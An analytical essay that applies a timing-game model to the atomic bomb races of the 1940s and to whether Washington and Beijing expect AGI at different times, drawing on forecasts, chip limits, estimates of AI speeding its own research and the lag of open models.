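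A disagreement also differs from a difference in costs because each side expects events to prove it right. If A is confident that the prize will arrive in year 5, it should also expect earlier signs that might change B's mind. Suppose B could switch at any moment from expecting the prize in year 10 to expecting it in year 5. If B switched after year 2.62, the two states would immediately race, and A would on average get no more than the follower's payoff.

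Waiting lets A launch at a lower cost, but A risks losing its lead if B changes its mind in the meantime. In the prize example, the saving outweighs the risk until year 3.62, provided that B's hazard rate of changing its mind is below about 0.88 a year. At a rate of 2 a year, which means A expects B to change its mind after six months on average, A would launch at year 3.09. A gradual shift in B's opinion therefore does not affect when A launches, but A could launch several months earlier if it thinks an event, such as a striking public demonstration, is about to convince B.

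*Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* contains a similar result for technology. One firm can already make a profitable new product, while its rival has an inferior version but may suddenly catch up at a random time. The gain from leading keeps rising on average for both, yet in every equilibrium one of them invests before the gap closes, because otherwise both would face a race when it did. Either firm can invest early, including the one that is behind.

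## Has one state rushed while its rival held back before?

The United States rushed to build the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, largely because its scientists feared that Germany would get there first. Germany had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and kept its research small. In the prize example, this corresponds to State A racing against a State B that had no plan to lead. The Soviet Union began a crash programme in August 1945, and American analysts wrongly expected the programme to take until about 1953. Both episodes can be compared with the prediction that a state which misreads its rival gives up a gain it could have had.

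### What each side expected in 1942

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Straßmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. After they published, physicists around the world soon saw that a bomb might be possible. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, attributes the American and Soviet programmes to the fear that Germany would build a bomb.

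Refugees from Europe pressed the case hardest. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum on how a bomb of almost pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would work. They badly underestimated how much uranium it needed, but they gave the British government a physical argument to act on. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led atomic research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. The warning also helped his case for a faster American programme.

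Germany and the United States were about level in reactor research. In early summer 1942, teams in Leipzig and Chicago showed within a month or two of each other that uranium could multiply neutrons, the particles that split its atoms.

But the German army had just decided not to expand its uranium project. Its weapons office, Army Ordnance, had run the project since September 1939, with 70 to 100 scientists. While Germany was winning quickly, it seemed to need no new weapon. When the war turned in the winter of 1941–42, Army Ordnance asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect nuclear weapons, according to Walker's *Nazis and the Bomb*. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take a great deal of resources and could not be built soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale and handed it to the Reich Research Council, which organised civilian research.

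Albert Speer, the armaments minister, supported the project after a meeting with the physicists in June 1942, but its goal was now a reactor. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket.

The German scientists disagreed about when a bomb would be possible. In 1945, Britain held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. In the transcript published by German History in Documents and Images, Hahn reacts to the news of Hiroshima by saying that he had expected a bomb to take another twenty years. Kurt Diebner, who had managed the project for the army, says they had always expected one bomb to take two years. In a later interview, published by the town of Haigerloch, the project's leading physicist,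 Werner Heisenberg, recalled thinking in 1942 that a bomb was impossible within two or three years. These recollections may be self-serving.

Even two years was too long for Germany's leaders to wait for a bomb. Heisenberg, quoted in Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*, said that they expected an early end to the war and forbade large projects that did not promise quick returns. A government that expects peace in 1943 has little use for a bomb in 1945. American planners, by contrast, sped up because a bomb might be decisive if the war lasted long enough, according to Reed (2025) in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*.

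Historians disagree about whether the two sides drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Walker argues that in the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or the United States fully understood bomb physics either. Reed objects that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and two Allied reports of 1941 had already covered the size of a bomb, its power and how to set it off. Popp and colleagues find no German equivalent, and note that Heisenberg does not seem to have calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. If they are right, the two sides disagreed at least partly because of private information, and a copy of the memorandum might have changed German minds.

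Germany had good reason to doubt its own chances. Popp and colleagues conclude that it could not have built a uranium bomb, and that building a few plutonium bombs would have required an all-out effort from about mid-1940 that was unlikely to succeed. Even the United States did not test a bomb until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

### Why the Americans did not slow down

The Allies had plenty of hints that Germany was holding back. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggested they had time to spare. Peierls followed the German journals for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays by Heisenberg. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, also thought the German project was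 making no progress.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept the British view as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. Two months later Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a German paper that seemed to show how far behind the Germans were, and warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

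A direct assurance from Germany would probably have met the same suspicion. Heisenberg later claimed he had tried to tell Allied scientists, through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, that the Germans were not building a bomb. Reed thinks such a message would have looked like disinformation and spurred the Allies on. Germany would have had good reason to send the same message if it had been secretly racing to build one.

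Groves's caution also makes sense if coming second would be a disaster. In the prize example, A gained 17.2 by waiting a year if B was a sceptic and lost nothing if B was racing, because following gave A the same 15.6 as rushing. If following instead gave A a payoff of −100, waiting would risk a loss of 115.6 for a gain of 17.2. It would be worthwhile only if A thought the chance that B was racing was less than about 13 per cent. A state in this position may rush even when most of the evidence indicates that its rival is holding back.

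The Allies became nearly certain about Germany's lack of progress only after they invaded Europe. A mission codenamed Alsos followed the Allied armies, searching laboratories and questioning scientists. In France it interviewed Frédéric Joliot. Several German physicists had visited or worked in his laboratory, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he believed the Germans had made little progress. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves appears not to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when Alsos captured the leading scientists and their materials.

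Alsos collected about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development, but it may have missed something. Walker describes a small group under Diebner that tested some kind of nuclear device in the last months of the war. Nobody knows the device's exact form, but it would have been far weaker than the American bombs.

The American programme continued even after it was clear that there was no race with Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who then left Los Alamos. Popp and colleagues argue that by 1944 the programme was so large and costly that stopping it was out of the question. Most of the money could not be recovered, so the remaining cost was the one that mattered, and a finished bomb still had a use because the United States was fighting Japan. The bomb's purpose had changed from deterring a nuclear rival to attacking a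 country that had no bomb.

The programme cost $2 billion and employed about 485,000 people at one time or another. Haste raised the cost, because the United States built plants for several methods at once without waiting to see which worked best. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee cost about $1.2 billion and had produced enough uranium for one bomb by mid-August 1945. The plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state cost about $390 million and, by the end of that year, could supply enough plutonium for a new bomb roughly every ten days.

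If the Americans had known that Germany was not racing, they could have tried the methods one at a time and dropped the poor ones. It is hard to say how much this would have saved, since in 1942 nobody could be sure that a plutonium bomb would work. A slower programme would not have had a bomb ready in August 1945.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* traces how reports of German research led to the Manhattan Project, which in turn helped to start a Soviet rush for the bomb. The Soviet Union did only modest atomic work during the war, but Stalin ordered a crash programme after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

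Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could be built. In Hoppe's model, the first adopter of a technology reveals this kind of information to its rivals, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls the knowledge an incalculable advantage for the Soviets. The Soviets also had spies in the American programme, technical information the Americans had published, and German specialists such as Nikolaus Riehl, whose team made uranium metal near Moscow.

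Even with this help, the Soviet programme took four years. The Americans had taken three years from the formal start of the Manhattan Project to their first test, after about three years of preliminary research. Poor ore was one Soviet handicap. The Americans controlled almost all the world's high-grade uranium ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent.

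American analysts put too much weight on that shortage, and their forecasts did not improve with time:

| Date of forecast | American forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

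The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA's "most probable" date was almost four years too late, and even its earliest date was about ten months too late. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. Not all members of Congress accepted that, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

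The analysts had good evidence. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only likely use for calcium this pure was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts knew this, but they trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed too little ore for such a programme. The surveys did not include the deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

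The CIA also did not know that the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor to make their plutonium, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. It did know that they could make heavy water, which some reactors need.

The Americans had also relied on their own experience, assuming that the Soviets would at best repeat the American timetable from whatever stage they seemed to have reached. As a result, the CIA expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Compton had reasoned similarly in 1942, when he assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did and so expected a German bomb too soon.

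A leader that overestimates how long its rival will take to catch up also overestimates the value of leading. A government that expected to be the only nuclear power from 1945 to mid-1953 would have counted on a monopoly of eight years, but the United States held one for only four.

An American aircraft collected evidence of the Soviet test within days. President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon nine months later. The hydrogen bomb fits fairly well with the prediction that a race begins once the sceptic changes its mind, although the American decision did not start the Soviet work.

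### Why the United States did not attack during its monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had a motive for a preventive attack, because its nuclear monopoly could not last. The historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset", meaning an advantage that shrinks with time, in the title of an article on American strategy after 1949.

Gentile, writing on American planning for preventive war, finds that the idea became widespread after 1945. Many Americans believed their country should never strike first, so leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it. The records therefore make it hard to tell how many leaders took the idea seriously, but Gentile still concludes that it influenced post-war planning. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved a report that treated the atomic bomb as a strategic weapon.

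The government lacked the means for a decisive attack. It had few bombs, and the air force was still working out how to use them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The late forecasts may also have made an attack seem less urgent. In July 1948 the US government believed it probably had five more years before the first Soviet bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, put the Soviet stockpile in 1955 at no more than 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. A three-year difference in the forecast date therefore also changed the size of the expected threat.

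This evidence does not prove that the forecasts restrained Washington. The CIA also advised throughout these years that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, which was a separate reason for patience. Talk of preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly favoured going to war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

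### Where the comparison with a timing game fails

In the prize example, the payoff arrives on the same date no matter who launches, but the date of an atomic bomb depended on who was building it. German scientists could therefore be right that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended, but wrong to be astonished that the Americans had one.

The war also changed the value of waiting. Launch costs fall by themselves in the prize example, but in 1942 the cost of building a bomb would have fallen mainly through research that somebody had to pay for, and people were dying every month the war went on. Germany also faced a deadline, since a bomb would be useless to it after defeat. A peacetime government that expects AGI late has no such deadline and can start later if it changes its mind.

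Germany was not entirely free to choose, either. In 1940 its economy was less than half the size of America's. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using almost 1 per cent of American electricity, which would have been about 3 per cent of Germany's, and Allied aircraft could have bombed any plant of that size. A state that is unable to lead is not holding back in the theory's sense, and its rival has less to fear from it than from a state that could launch tomorrow but prefers to wait.

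Unlike the players in most of the models, the United States and Germany could not watch each other. The Americans kept their programme secret mainly to hide it from Germany, and German intelligence apparently had no idea of its scale. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) found that historians had published very little on what the Germans knew. Still, German scientists seeking funds in 1942 warned that the Americans were apparently working on such weapons, according to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that a Foreign Office contact had once told him of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Neither warning led Germany to start a crash programme.

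In the second contest, Soviet spies reported on the American programme while it was still under way, but the Americans had to infer Soviet progress from calcium shipments, old geological surveys and letters that German scientists sent home.

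## Do Washington and Beijing expect AGI at different times?

The leading American laboratories expect very powerful AI within a few years. Most Chinese officials and their advisers have seemed to expect it later, or to doubt that today's methods will produce it. But official statements on both sides seldom include dates, and a government may hold back for reasons unrelated to when it expects AGI.

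In the prize example, B becomes willing to lead a year later if it expects the prize in year 10 instead of year 5, or if its programme costs 28 per cent more, perhaps because chips are scarce. The delay is the same if B agrees on year 5 but thinks leading is worth only 78 more than following, instead of 100. A could not tell these cases apart by watching B, but different things would end the delay in each. A striking demonstration of AI might change B's mind about the date, whereas only more or better chips would relieve a shortage.

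### How short timelines reached Washington

American worry about an AI race with China predates the belief that AGI is near. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the worry to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

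According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. The last idea concerns the size of the payoff rather than its timing, so it could justify chip controls even to an official who expected AGI in twenty years.

The Trump administration has been less united. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said winning the race meant having the world run on American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, but a government could want that dominance whether or not it expects AGI soon.

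President Trump now talks about superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that "we have to watch it". It is hard to tell from this word what he expects, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" as another name for AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was clearer about the date when she called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that action could not wait until 2027.

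### What the laboratories and their critics forecast

Many researchers at the leading American laboratories expect AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls this the dominant American theory of how AGI will arrive. The table draws on forecasts collected in *Does China care about AGI?* (Qian and Chan, 2026).

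| Speaker | When | Expected event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2026 to 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI could do most or all of a software engineer's current work | Mid-2026 to early 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar work | February to August 2027 |
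| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | By early 2026 | AI builds its own next generation (a target) | 2028 |
| A senior researcher at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory | 2025 | AI could take over human work | 2035 to 2045 |

The American dates are roughly a decade earlier than the Chinese one, but they refer to different events, and a single researcher cannot represent a country. The American speakers also run companies that benefit from high expectations.

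Scientists outside these companies' leadership disagree widely. Chan names Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy as prominent Western researchers who doubt such rapid progress. LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, even disagree about whether current kinds of large models can lead to AGI. "The American view" is therefore mostly the view of a few laboratories and the officials who listen to them.

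Those laboratories have not become more cautious about dates. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expects transformational effects "in the coming years" and hopes that democracies will have a commanding lead over China by then. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would matter greatly. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that this is one executive's assessment and that nobody has yet built an AI that develops its successor without human help.

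Amodei and Altman have also said that their companies slowed internal development in 2026, and Altman said this hurt his company's competitive position. If so, the slowdown is better evidence of what they believe than any forecast, because acting on that belief meant giving up part of their companies' lead.

### The case that Beijing prefers adoption

Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, gives three reasons why Beijing is not focused on AGI. Chinese officials are unsure how fast AI will progress and whether today's methods can produce AGI. They do not think the first country to reach AGI wins everything. And they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that benefits a country when it is widely used.

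Some evidence suggests that Chinese policy advisers and legislators did not expect AGI soon. After ChatGPT's success, The Wire China reported that most of China's influential policy advisers still did not think AGI was imminent. They saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes an account of the 2024 meeting of China's legislature, according to which most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal with little relevance to the economy, although some had called for an AGI moonshot a year earlier.

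Chan's other two reasons concern the prize. At a conference in Beijing in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent, argued that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. He may be wrong about how fast followers can catch up, but a government that agrees with him has less reason to lead, even if it expects AGI next year.

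Chan also lists three signs that would suggest a sprint, and found none of them in February 2026. If Beijing were sprinting, it would import as many advanced American chips as it could, pool the country's computing power, and keep its best models secret. Instead, it was balancing chip imports against support for Chinese chipmakers, had not taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and was promoting open-source models that anyone can download.

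These signs are useful because they do not depend on what officials say in public. But they show only that Beijing was not running a crash programme, and a government that expected AGI soon could still hold back.

### The case that this view is out of date

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI and AI adoption together. It cites a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020 and local AGI programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai. It also cites a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, where Xi Jinping spoke of the need to seize the initiative in AI and win an advantage.

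Rinehart draws the opposite conclusion from the same meeting, because Xi also called for an application-oriented approach. Analysts also disagree about the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Jamestown Foundation links these goals to AGI, but Chan and Transformer both note that the plan never mentions AGI. Jamestown's argument works only if official support for large models and AI agents counts as support for AGI.

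Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks but does not necessarily match human ability. When the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can generalise, in contrast to AI that can do only specific tasks.

That explanation fits the 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) less well. In Qian's translation, the plan includes a commitment to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence covers general-purpose large models separately. If the planners had meant only general-purpose AI, they would have had little reason to list the two separately. The plan also names multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and Chinese scientists had already described the route to AGI in similar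 terms.

The plan's wording is good evidence that AGI has become an accepted research goal in Beijing, but weak evidence of when Beijing expects it. The passage sets no deadline, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Transformer takes "explore" to mean that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. In April 2026, after the plan came out, Chan still told a US House committee that achieving AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

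Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further in a chapter published in June 2026, writing that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the Five-Year Plan. The chapter is in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. The latest Chinese policy Lu cites dates from January 2026, so the chapter may have been out of date when it appeared.

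Lu contrasts an American path, centred on ever more capable models, with a Chinese one that uses computing networks, data and practical applications to spread AI through the economy. Lu sees China as hedging, because nobody can predict when AGI will arrive or which method will produce it. A country that hedges is less certain of the date than its rival, but it doesn't necessarily expect a later one. Lu also traces American preparations for AGI back to a 2016 White House report on AI in general. American readers can likewise interpret China's general AI plans as preparations for AGI, so each side may overestimate how long the other has been racing.

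*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tries to determine China's aims. It considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that a messy, still-developing mix of all four fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. CNAS deliberately makes no judgement about when AGI will arrive, and its assessment of Beijing's priorities does not establish when Beijing expects it.

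### What Chinese companies mean by AGI

Chinese executives are much less reserved about AGI than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence would follow. Earlier that year he had said Alibaba wanted AGI because wages make up about half of the world's output, so an AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry of all. These remarks show confidence that AGI will come and a high estimate of its value, but none of them gives a date. But Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI.

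Many Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. According to Qian, they expect human-level intelligence to require a body, usually a robot, that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. Robots learn more slowly than software can rewrite itself, so this kind of AGI would take longer. A scientist in Beijing who expects this kind of AGI in 2040 could agree with an engineer in San Francisco that software will automate AI research by 2028.

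Where the two countries disagree, the cause looks more like differing priors than private information. Researchers on both sides publish a great deal and know each other's theories. They disagree about how intelligence works, and exchanging laboratory results might not change their views.

The disagreement may also matter less in practice than speeches suggest. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai claimed in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement. Automating coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so a Chinese laboratory could come close to the American goal without its government deciding to race.

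### What chip limits explain

American technology companies plan to spend far more than Chinese ones. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, according to Brookings. In 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to spend about $52 billion over three years, the largest by a private Chinese company at the time. Chan partly attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption to its limited access to computing power and capital.

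In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, staged a debate on whether China was held back by a lack of chips or a lack of belief in AGI. One side argued that Chinese firms would build giant clusters if not for American export controls on chips. The other replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small and often underused sites. ChinaTalk judged the second argument stronger and found no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon.

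Chip limits may themselves influence beliefs about AGI. Qian suggests that a shortage gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories in which computing power is not decisive and AGI is far enough away for China's chips to improve. American laboratories, which have plenty of chips, have a similar reason to favour theories in which computing power is decisive. Easing the shortage would lower the cost of a Chinese programme and, if Qian is right, might also lead Chinese researchers to expect AGI sooner. Both changes would bring B's preemption date forward.

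### Is the gap narrowing?

Chinese companies and scientists seem to take recursive self-improvement seriously. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In December, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

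The evidence about the government is more mixed. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's editors would have had little reason to print the warning if they thought such an event was centuries away. But the article may reflect only the journal's view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

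One of Chan's three signs may be changing too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limiting exports of its most advanced models. But Xi praised open source again at the conference, and the heads of Chinese laboratories said nobody in government had pressed them to close their models.

Washington and Beijing could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree on what to do about it. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, wrote in early 2025 that the world was already moving from weak AI to strong AI. Later, at the Hong Kong forum, he rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and said that "development is paramount". Chinese experts can therefore expect rapid progress but see less danger in it than Amodei does.

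Chinese companies may also see a smaller prize. jacquesthibs has the impression that they now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, the stage at which many Americans expect the largest advantage. If so, the first launch would move less as the two sides' expected dates converged. Suppose B expects the prize in year 10 and thinks leading is worth 78 more than following. Its preemption date is then year 4.62, so A waits until year 4. If B agreed on year 5 but kept its lower estimate of the lead's value, the first launch would come at year 3.62, less than five months earlier. It would move to year 2.62 only if B also accepted A's estimate of that value.

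## Does reaching AGI first pay more than following?

Following probably has a higher payoff than leading if AI improves slowly after reaching AGI, but leading has the higher payoff if AI improves too fast for anyone to catch up. Researchers call this speed "takeoff". The evidence from 2026 favours following for now, because rivals match new models within months and AI does not yet speed up its own development enough to keep accelerating unaided. But AI is speeding up its own development more and more, so rivals who begin by waiting could end up racing.

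The earlier copying example, in which a technology is worth 100 and costs 60 to develop, gives a simple test:

L − F = value of the head start − (cost of developing − cost of copying)

If developing a technology first costs 60 and copying it costs 20, the follower saves 40, so leading pays more only if the head start is worth more than 40. For AGI, people disagree about how long the head start would last and what the leader could do with it.

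### The case for a lasting lead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument before rejecting it. AGI could do most human work, including research, so the state that controlled it would grow richer and invent faster than its rivals. It could then use its wealth and technology to build weapons. Eventually it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to dominate the world. The follower's payoff, F, would then be very low, because the follower would have to accept the leader's terms.

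The argument for a first-mover advantage is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. A state a few months ahead would have better automated researchers than its rival, so it would pull further ahead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that even a small gap in technical skill could grow into a large gap in power between companies or states.

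### How far AI already speeds up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work, but that full automation is not inevitable.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no more researchers or chips than today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many tests of AI models. Their calculation works as follows:

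1. In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, meaning they need less computing power for the same capability.
2. That adds about 0.065 points to the ECI.
3. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1 per cent. Each full point must therefore raise it by about 15 per cent.

Productivity actually seems to rise by about 9 per cent per ECI point. The ECI rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, an extra 1 per cent of research effort leads to a further increase of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.3 per cent, and so on towards zero. Reaching the threshold over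 the same 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain in productivity.

The 9 per cent estimate could be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their gains and engineering is only part of research. But it is also an average over a period in which the feedback was growing, so the current figure could be higher. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

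The threshold is uncertain. If the returns to research effort were about 1.8 times as high as Cunningham and colleagues assume, 9 per cent would be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several things could still hold back a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. Automated researchers need chips for their experiments, new training data may be hard to get, and the easiest improvements to algorithms may run out. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also think the acceleration is more likely to come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. A state that led in those fields might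 gain a great deal in cyber operations and much less in manufacturing.

### How quickly followers catch up

A follower can read a leader's published methods, download an open model, or train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin notes that most or all laboratories distil each other's models, and that Chinese ones usually publish detailed papers with each major release. If these routes fail, a state can try to steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop a determined attempt by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.

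Waiting also saves money. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. A follower gets these savings without paying for the research if the improvements leak or are published.

The lag between open and closed models is the best measure of how long catching up takes. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

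The leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this is also a rough measure of the distance between the two countries. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

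Other comparisons give a similar range:

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
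| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only two to three months. The different tests don't clearly show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

All these figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that laboratories do not always release their best models. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research would be further ahead than outside tests could show, and rivals could not distil that model. AISI's result covers only hacking, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking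 than the strongest closed American models.

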